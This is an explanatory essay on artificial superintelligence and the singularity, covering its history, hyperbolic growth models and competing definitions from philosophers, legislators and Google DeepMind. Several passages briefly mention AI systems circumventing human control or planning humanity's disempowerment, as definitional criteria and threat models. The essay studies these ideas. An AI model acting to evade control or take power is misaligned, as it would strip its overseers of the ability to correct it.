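# Artificial superintelligence as a singularity: would machine intelligence dwarf human intelligence?

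## The claim, its origins, and what "singularity" means

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The singularity is a break in history that some writers expect machine intelligence to cause. Defenders of the strong form of this idea hold that machines will eventually surpass people in intelligence by about as much as people surpass chimpanzees or mice, and that human affairs will not continue in recognisable form afterwards.

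The idea is about as old as research on artificial intelligence. Mathematicians and statisticians sketched it in the 1950s and 1960s, a science-fiction writer and an inventor popularised it between 1983 and 2005, and philosophers have since debated it in journals. Industry has taken up part of it as a goal. According to the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), many of the largest AI organisations now aim within a decade to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Most of the study concerns what could follow AGI.

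### Four claims in one

The strong form of the idea bundles together four claims:

1. Machines can greatly exceed people in intelligence.
2. The gap would open quickly, over months or years and not over generations.
3. People could not understand what lies beyond it.
4. The gap would decide who holds power.

Each could be true while others are false. Machines might end up far above people after a century of small steps, with time to adjust to each. Or progress might be explosive for a year and then level off slightly above the best human experts. People might still be able to understand what a superior machine produces, since they could check a proof line by line even if no person would have found it. An intellect of any quality also needs computers, electricity and some means of acting, and the people who control those might keep power. Conversely, millions of copies of a human-level system,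 working day and night, could shift power a good deal without any gap in intelligence.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the claim into three parts: a quantity (here, the general intelligence of machines), a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad means a discontinuity in power, after which the human future depends largely on how people deal with artificial agents. Other writers mean a discontinuity in what people can foresee or understand. The two are worth distinguishing because evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

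### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers have built a lot on this sentence, but it is Ulam's paraphrase and does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's published worries from the period were different. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe because it could keep spreading over more territory, and that it was now running out of room.

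The phrase also has an exact meaning in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than climbing smoothly to infinity. We can't tell from one sentence whether the two men meant the phrase this strictly, but the image fits an unpredictable future better than one of runaway growth.

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He said people should feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep it subordinate by switching it off now and then (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

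The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959): people could set a sufficiently good machine to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

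Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it. Quotations often omit this condition. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the paper that did most to bring the argument to philosophers' attention, ends its quotation just before the condition, while *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post from November, includes it. Good's 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good (1962) had wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

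"Unquestionably" is a strong word for this argument, which doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an early attempt to quantify this. He imagined artificial computer scientists joining the human ones and making computers cheaper, which would make more artificial computer scientists affordable. The resulting equations reached infinity within a few years.

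Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this idea in a 1983 opinion article, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* popularized it. In the essay, Vinge remarked that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reprint of the essay, he reasoned that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments much faster still would, he argued, create a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower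 animals. His argument relies on this greater speed and does not require machines to have a faculty that people lack, as mice lack language.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed the book at the time and reposted his review this autumn, summarises its prediction in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Kurzweil expected progress in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to accelerate until it almost instantaneously changed what it means to be human. People would re-engineer their own bodies and minds as machines outstripped them. Kurzweil's argument relied mainly on Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and most of the later authors also named dates.

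### Four meanings of the word

By 2005 "singularity" had several meanings, so people who disagree about whether it will happen are sometimes talking about different events. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity). He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 sorted writers into an "accelerating change" school, an "event horizon" school and an "intelligence explosion" school. Together, the two lists contain four different meanings.

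In the strict sense, a singularity is a date at which a growth formula diverges, meaning that the quantity it describes grows without limit as the date approaches. The function 1/x has a singularity of this kind at x = 0. An equation can have a singularity even if nothing in the world follows it that far.

Vinge's singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the 1993 essay, Vinge called it a point where "our old models must be discarded". Yudkowsky named this school after the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from within which no light can reach an outside observer. Such a horizon depends on the observer as much as on the machine, and it doesn't require growth to become infinite. Whether one really exists is disputed.

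Kurzweil's singularity is steadily accelerating change. Long-running exponential trends continue, and their later stages dwarf the earlier ones. This requires no single decisive event and no machine that redesigns itself. In a current example from Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

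Good's singularity is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. The forum LessWrong, where much of the later discussion took place, defines this explosion as a feedback loop in which each system builds a more intelligent successor "until some limit is reached", which is conjectured to be far above human intelligence. Its writers call the process a hard takeoff if it reaches that limit very quickly and a soft takeoff otherwise. Chalmers adds that an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed are logically independent. Machines could keep doubling their speed without becoming more intelligent, or become more intelligent at a constant speed.

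Writers easily slip from one meaning to another. Vinge described the coming change as an "exponential runaway", but an exponential curve stays finite at every point in time. Genewein and colleagues concede in a footnote that only one family of curves leads to an actual singularity and that the word has come to be used for rapid growth in general.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let I stand for the intelligence of the best machines, in units of its starting level, so that I = 1 at time zero. (Whether intelligence can be put on such a scale is a hard problem of its own; grant it for the sake of the arithmetic.)

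Suppose that machines improve at a fixed percentage rate:

dI/dt = kI

The solution is I = e^(kt), which is exponential growth. With k = 1/18 per month, I doubles every 12.5 months, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as long as going from 1 to 2. The curve gets very steep, but its value is finite at every date.

Now let the percentage rate rise with I, on the thought that cleverer machines are better at improving machines. The simplest way is to replace the constant rate k by kI:

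dI/dt = kI²

This is hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by I² and integrating from t = 0 gives 1 − 1/I = kt, so I = 1/(1 − kt). With the same k as before, I = 1/(1 − t/18). As t approaches 18, the denominator approaches zero and I grows without bound.

| Month | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 13.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 16.2 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 17.82 | 2.69 | 100 |
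| 18 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 36 | 7.39 | −1 |

The doublings take 9 months, then 4.5, then 2.25, and so on. The series adds up to 18, so infinitely many doublings fit into 18 months. Yudkowsky made the same argument about computing speed in 1996. If the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, the whole infinite sequence takes four years. In the bottom row of the table, the formula gives a negative value for intelligence, which suggests that it no longer works by that point.

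The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence contains a model with a curve of this shape. By Thorstad's account, intelligence in the model first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at month 18. Thorstad compares this with exponential growth to show how much stronger the model's assumption is. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years.

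If dI/dt = kI^p, the curve diverges for every exponent p above 1, not only for p = 2, at time 1/(k(p − 1)). With p = 1.1 and the same k, it diverges after 180 months, or 15 years. With p = 1, growth is exponential and the curve never diverges. A singularity in the strict sense therefore occurs only if p is above 1, and a short run of data is unlikely to show whether it is. After nine months, the curve with p = 1.1 is at 1.67 and the exponential curve is at 1.65. No existing measure of machine intelligence is good enough to tell those apart.

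Solomonoff's model reaches the squared term by a more natural route. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start; let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start; and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Money buys researchers, so dc/dt = Rx. Researchers make computing cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to their number, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size. Eliminating x leaves

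dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and once c is large the squared term swamps the rest. Solomonoff's main case had R = 0.1, which is enough spending to add a tenth of the human community's capacity each year at the starting price. The community then becomes infinite in about 11 years. Ten times the spending brings the date forward to under five years, and a tenth of it puts the date back to about 21. The date is oddly insensitive to money, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

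Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to occur. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are ceasing to hold. The weak point here was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Until then, the fall had required a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. "Though infinity is a bit high", Solomonoff wrote, growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years seemed very likely. He thought a scientific community a hundred times its existing size would be quite enough to upset the world.

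### A curve that reached infinity last month

One well-known formula of this kind has just passed its date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the growth of the human population. For most species crowding lowers the growth rate, because individuals compete for food. People communicate and cooperate, von Foerster reasoned, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster for being large. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of approximately 1. That is the squared equation again, with people in place of machine intelligence. The fit to 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

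N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The denominator vanishes on 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks its real suggestion was that social, biological or ecological limits would curb the growth.

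The curve itself was serious, and for a long time it worked. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993, and Willms notes that at the halfway point, in 1994, the real population was above the projection. Yakovenko, fitting data through 2023, still finds hyperbolic growth after about 1700 and extrapolates a singularity in 2030. But von Foerster's formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, and the world today has a little over 8 billion. In Cohen's view, the equation left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children.

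A date of divergence is therefore best read as the latest time by which something the equation omits must have taken over. We cannot learn from the equation what that will be or how early it will happen. For population, it happened about three decades early, after centuries in which the equation's fit to the data would have seemed to confirm it. Thorstad is sceptical, arguing that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that growth will stay fast across many orders of magnitude, which a steep curve up to the present does not show. Genewein and colleagues accept that frictions normally bend such curves into an S-shape well before the singularity, but add that nobody knows where the frictions will set in for AI research done by AI.

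The failure of the doomsday formula is grounds for dismissing infinite growth, but it doesn't show how high a curve will rise before it levels off. World population stopped following the formula's hyperbola and still grew from 3 billion to 8 billion. Chalmers grants that physical law rules out infinite intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. If he is right, machine intelligence could level off long before the date when its curve would reach infinity and still be far above human intelligence.

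### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI systems now do work that until recently only skilled specialists could do, and some that no specialist had managed. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. In mathematics, AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI's systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. In software, AI rewrote Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, in a different programming language in under two weeks. It also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Some of this work took a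 great deal of computing, but Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of any fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. The automation of AI research, on which Good's argument depends, has begun. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thinks it slightly more plausible at present that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged than that it will take over the economy.

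## What counts as superintelligence

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Later writers kept the idea but changed which people the machine must beat, by how much, at how many tasks, and what time and equipment the people get. So a machine about as capable as an average office worker could count as superintelligent under one US Senate bill, while a machine that outperformed every living expert might not under Chalmers's definition.

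### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

The usual starting point is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as "any intellect" that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit Bostrom with formalising the term this way, then criticise the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale.

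In Bostrom's definition, "any intellect" can include organisations and enhanced people as well as machines, while "virtually all domains" excludes specialists. Bostrom pointed out that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat people at arithmetic, but thought the deeper issues arose only with machines general enough to substitute for people in all areas. The definition doesn't quantify "greatly" or specify which humans to compare against. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom wrote that a machine that keeps improving after it reaches human level will at some point equal the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and he placed "strong superintelligence" far beyond that point. An intellect could therefore be superintelligent by the general definition and still be far less capable than humanity as a whole.

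Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence* summarizes as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and Bostrom suggested that it might partly cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment. Its speed would not make a bacterial culture grow faster, so if the culture took a day to grow, the mind would experience a wait of nearly three years.

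A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It does best on work that splits into parts its members can do in parallel. Adding members or organising the existing ones better could improve it.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in the companion entry *Quality superintelligence*. It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks they can already do.

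Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), only the quality form resembles the advantage that people have over mice. Making a mouse think faster or work with other mice would not give it human intelligence. The speed and collective forms need not involve any single thought that a person could not have had. Someone who finds the comparison with mice absurd can therefore consistently accept those two forms, which may be enough to change the world. The boundary is not sharp, though. A problem that would take a human mind ten thousand years of unbroken thought is out of reach for people in practice, but a fast enough copy of an ordinary mind could solve it.

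### As far above people as people are above mice

Chalmers includes a comparison with animals in his definition of superintelligence. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is far above human level, for example at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

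The steps are very uneven. A machine slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person alive would be AI+, but to become AI++ it would still have to improve by as much as the gap between a mouse and a genius. Chalmers seems to have meant the mouse as an illustration of "far greater" rather than an exact threshold, since he introduces it with "say". Even so, this is the definition that matches the strong form of the singularity claim.

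Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, which rules out Bostrom's speed superintelligence. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, to avoid having to settle whether the machine is conscious or really understands anything. These two stipulations conflict slightly, because a faster mind behaves differently in any test with a time limit. An examiner applying both would have to give each candidate as much time as it could use.

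"As far beyond" also needs a way to measure distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent person scores 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if distance means the difference between scores, or at 10,000 if it means the ratio. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes some measure of intelligence that applies to arbitrary systems, and that one might question whether any exists.

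### Definitions for campaigners and legislators

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The call does not define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context below it says many AI companies aim to build a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

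A machine that outperforms "all humans" might outperform each person individually, or it might outperform everyone working together, which is close to Bostrom's strong superintelligence. The first reading is more natural, but thousands of people signed the sentence, and they may not all have had the same machine in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the Statement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The Statement does not include this claim. If it did, nobody could ever meet its condition for lifting the ban, which requires that superintelligence can be built controllably.

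Legislators need a definition that a court could apply, and they have set the bar for intelligence much lower. The senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Under the bill, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

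- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

An AI that only equals people meets the second condition, and "most" domains is a much weaker requirement than "virtually all". According to BillTrack50's summary, a different Senate bill, from July 2025, defined AGI in nearly the same words, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, superintelligence therefore differs from AGI in its autonomy and the danger of losing control, not in greater intelligence. In general use, however, "superintelligence" refers to AI that surpasses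 AGI, as Roll Call noted in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The difference between "match" and "exceed" affected the scope of a proposed law a year later. In early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their forthcoming bill, proposed to prohibit any system that could match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would have outlawed AGI, the declared aim of much of the industry. The bill they introduced later that month covered only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The choice of verb matters because the penalties run to 20 years in prison.

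Sanders and Casar also included a second criterion, and meeting either one is enough. A system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity counts as superintelligent, whatever else it can or can't do. A machine with exceptional skill in strategy and weapons design might qualify even if it were mediocre at everything else. This criterion may be sensible in a law meant to prevent catastrophe, but it makes the link between superintelligence and power true by definition, so it can't be used to find out whether more intelligent machines would in fact gain power.

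### Google DeepMind's bar: a whole research field, ten years, 2010's tools

Genewein and colleagues compare machines with large groups of people. They say artificial superintelligence must have superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which excludes systems such as AlphaGo that are superhuman in only one domain. They set no exact threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages performance over all computable tasks.

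Genewein and colleagues refer to *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024), a scale with five levels. Its "competent" level corresponds to what they call AGI. Its highest level, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform individual experts on virtually all tasks, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts. They chose groups because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, as current language models already do, and comparing it with a group avoids the hard question of whether it is one mind or many.

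The human side of the comparison is a hypothetical group that is well coordinated and may recruit from the entire world population. Its score is the best it could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size.

Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with a group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would at least have to outperform such groups reliably and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

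If we take 20,000 experts as the low end of "tens of thousands", ten years of their work comes to 200,000 expert-years. The machine has about one year to produce something better. One spectacular success would not be enough, because the machine must be able to do this for virtually any problem.

The date is there because people can do more with the same brains as their instruments, software and education improve, so the standard a machine has to beat keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues point out that if people may use any technology they can invent, they could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence to do the work, and no machine could ever count as superhuman. Experts with 2010 technology, two years before the image-recognition network AlexNet helped start the present era of AI, could not do this within their ten years.

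A drawback of fixing the date is that the standard compares machines with the experts of 2010, not with the people alive when such a system arrives. Those people will have decades of newer tools, including AI systems only slightly weaker than the new one. A company that uses those tools well might itself outperform the experts of 2010 on many problems. A system could therefore meet the standard with only a modest lead over the people around it, and that lead is what matters for questions about power.

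A fixed date also doesn't stop people from changing their minds about which tasks matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". People could similarly revise what counts as "virtually all tasks of human interest" to include more tasks or fewer.

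Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that needs no date, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people working with a powerful AI may still contribute something long after the AI has surpassed unaided experts. Second, readers may wrongly conclude that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no further thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

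### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to particular systems to make them easier to compare. The company has 100,000 employees and today's tools. The fast mind is a typical person's, and both it and the copied worker run as software. "AI++" is Chalmers's level, and "DeepMind bar" is the comparison with the experts of 2010.

| Case | Bostrom's definition | AI++ | Campaigners' statement | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | DeepMind bar |
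|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Large company | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human mind, 1,000 times faster | Yes, speed form | No | Doubtful | Probably | No |
| Million copies of an average worker | Depends on their organisation | No | Doubtful | Probably, even for one copy | Probably not |
| Above all experts in every field but one | Yes, if far above | Only if the gap is mouse-sized | Yes, if well above | Yes, if autonomous and able to alter itself | Not on this evidence |

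The chess engine fails in every column because it is far ahead only at chess. The company fails for a different reason in almost every column. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, which rules out a present-day company because it is one. Nor can a company outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. It can design an airliner, which no individual could, but it probably doesn't employ the world's best mathematician or best poet. The Senate bill excludes companies because it covers only artificial systems. The DeepMind bar is roughly the performance of a large corporation, though a present-day one would exceed it at some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, because it has newer tools.

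The definitions disagree most about the accelerated mind. It clearly fits Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence, but by Chalmers's definition it has gained no intelligence. Against the DeepMind bar, it does 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year, compared with 200,000 years for a group of 20,000 experts working for ten years. But its thousand years are consecutive, while the experts can't pursue any one line of reasoning for longer than ten years, so it could outperform them on a problem where each step depends on the last. It would lose to them on most large projects. Speed also doesn't help with a proof that a typical person would never find, given any amount of time.

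A million copies of an average worker have the opposite strengths. They supply a million working years annually, five times what the DeepMind bar requires, but none of it at expert level. Genewein and colleagues observe that people could train one instance of a digital system as a specialist and then duplicate it in large numbers, so copies that can learn would soon exceed the average worker. Copies that cannot learn would do very well at routine work such as checking invoices and badly at theoretical physics. Whether the million would qualify under Bostrom's collective form depends on how well they coordinate, because employers with more than a million human workers already exist and nobody calls them superintelligent.

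Oddly, just one of the million copies of an average worker could qualify as superintelligence under the Senate bill. The copy matches human performance across most tasks, if "human" means the average human. It would meet the bill's other conditions if it also works autonomously and might be able to rewrite its own software beyond its owners' control.

Whether the last case counts as superintelligence depends on which field is missing. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant" for AI that is superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. A system that lacks one field out of hundreds is nearly the reverse, and "virtually all" and "essentially all" seem meant to allow such exceptions. If the system can't decipher Etruscan inscriptions, almost everyone would still call it superintelligent. If it can't carry a plan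 through over several years, it would need people for almost everything important. A definition that only counts fields treats these gaps alike. The obsolescence definition would exclude the system in either case, since a team of human specialists in the missing field would improve its results. It is also unclear whether the system would meet the DeepMind bar, because a machine that beats each expert individually might not beat 20,000 of them working together.

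The definitions can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A machine that is as far beyond the best human thinkers in intelligence as they are beyond a mouse, but needs a century to answer each question, would qualify as AI++, which has no speed requirement. It would fail the DeepMind standard, which requires an answer in about a year, and Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence, which requires at least human speed.

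The reverse case is more likely to arise. If software equaled a good human expert in every field and ran ten times as fast as a person, 100,000 copies would do a million expert-years of work in one year. Each copy would also get through ten consecutive years of thought, as long as the human group had. If the copies coordinated about as well as people do, they should pass the DeepMind bar comfortably. Yet each copy would be at most slightly above the most intelligent human in Chalmers's sense, and only because no human is an expert in everything. Counting all the copies as a single mind raises the score, but that mind would exceed a person roughly as a research field exceeds one of its members. Unlike a mouse, a person can join a research field, read its papers and find mistakes in them.

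## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

People discussing superintelligence often picture a line with a mouse near one end, a person further along and a machine far beyond the person. This treats intelligence as something that comes in amounts, like height. Some critics deny that it does and conclude that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Their objection matters more for some versions of the singularity claim than for others, because the versions differ a lot in how much measurement they require.

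### What each version of the claim needs

The simplest claim is that one mind beats another at every task. Mathematicians call this relation dominance, and checking it takes only a list of tasks and a winner for each. A new laptop dominates a home computer from 1985 because it is faster and has more memory and storage. We can see this without a single measure of overall computer quality.

Minds are seldom easy to compare on one scale. Kelly (2017) points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and no person can do that. To rank people above squirrels, someone has to decide how much remembering acorns counts relative to doing arithmetic. The resulting ranking shows who is ahead but not by how much.

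A claim about how much more intelligent one system is than another requires a finer scale than a ranking. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Elo ratings in chess, we can compare the sizes of differences. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so we can say that one thing is twice another. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water.

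An IQ score shows where a person ranks among other people, not an absolute amount of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain that testers fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and an IQ of 1,000 has no useful meaning. Legg and Hutter reject IQ for machines partly because the comparison group would keep changing as technology advanced.

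| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Machines beat people at virtually every task | A list of tasks and a winner for each |
| Machines are more intelligent overall | A way to weigh tasks against each other |
| Machines are as far above people as people are above mice | A way to compare the sizes of gaps |
| Machines are 1,000 times as intelligent as people | A unit and a true zero |

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires little more than a list of domains and a wide margin in each. Good's intelligence explosion requires a measure of only one ability, skill at designing machines, and Chalmers has a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. But Chalmers's comparison with a mouse requires differences in intelligence to have measurable sizes. Loosemore and Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, need a ratio scale, because their minimum target is general intelligence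 "2–3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level".

Growth curves also need a scale. On the hyperbolic curve I = 1/(1 − t/18), intelligence starts at 1 and goes to infinity at month 18. We can describe the same machines with another number, J = 1 − 1/I. When I is 1, 2, 10 and 100, J is 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Both numbers put the machines in the same order at every date, but J rises by exactly 1/18 every month until it reaches its ceiling of 1, so what looks like an explosion in I is steady progress in J. If we know only the order, we can't say which description is right.

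Speed, the number of copies, the cost of a task and the share of attempts that fail all have a true zero, so "a thousand times faster" is a clear claim. Calling a machine "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to give every possible mind a single number. They informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a better agent keeps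 count and changes its guess if they seem biased.

The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has a high K.

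Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule "add two" and a fourth-degree polynomial whose next value is 58, but testers count only 10 as correct.

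Suppose, with invented scores, that only three environments existed:

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Third | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Legg–Hutter sum** | | | **0.232** | **0.157** |
| **Plain average** | | | **0.67** | **0.83** |

Agent B gets a perfect score in two of the three environments but still loses, because the first environment carries 89 percent of the total weight. With equal weights, B wins by a wide margin. Neither agent matches or beats the other in every environment, so the ranking depends on the weights.

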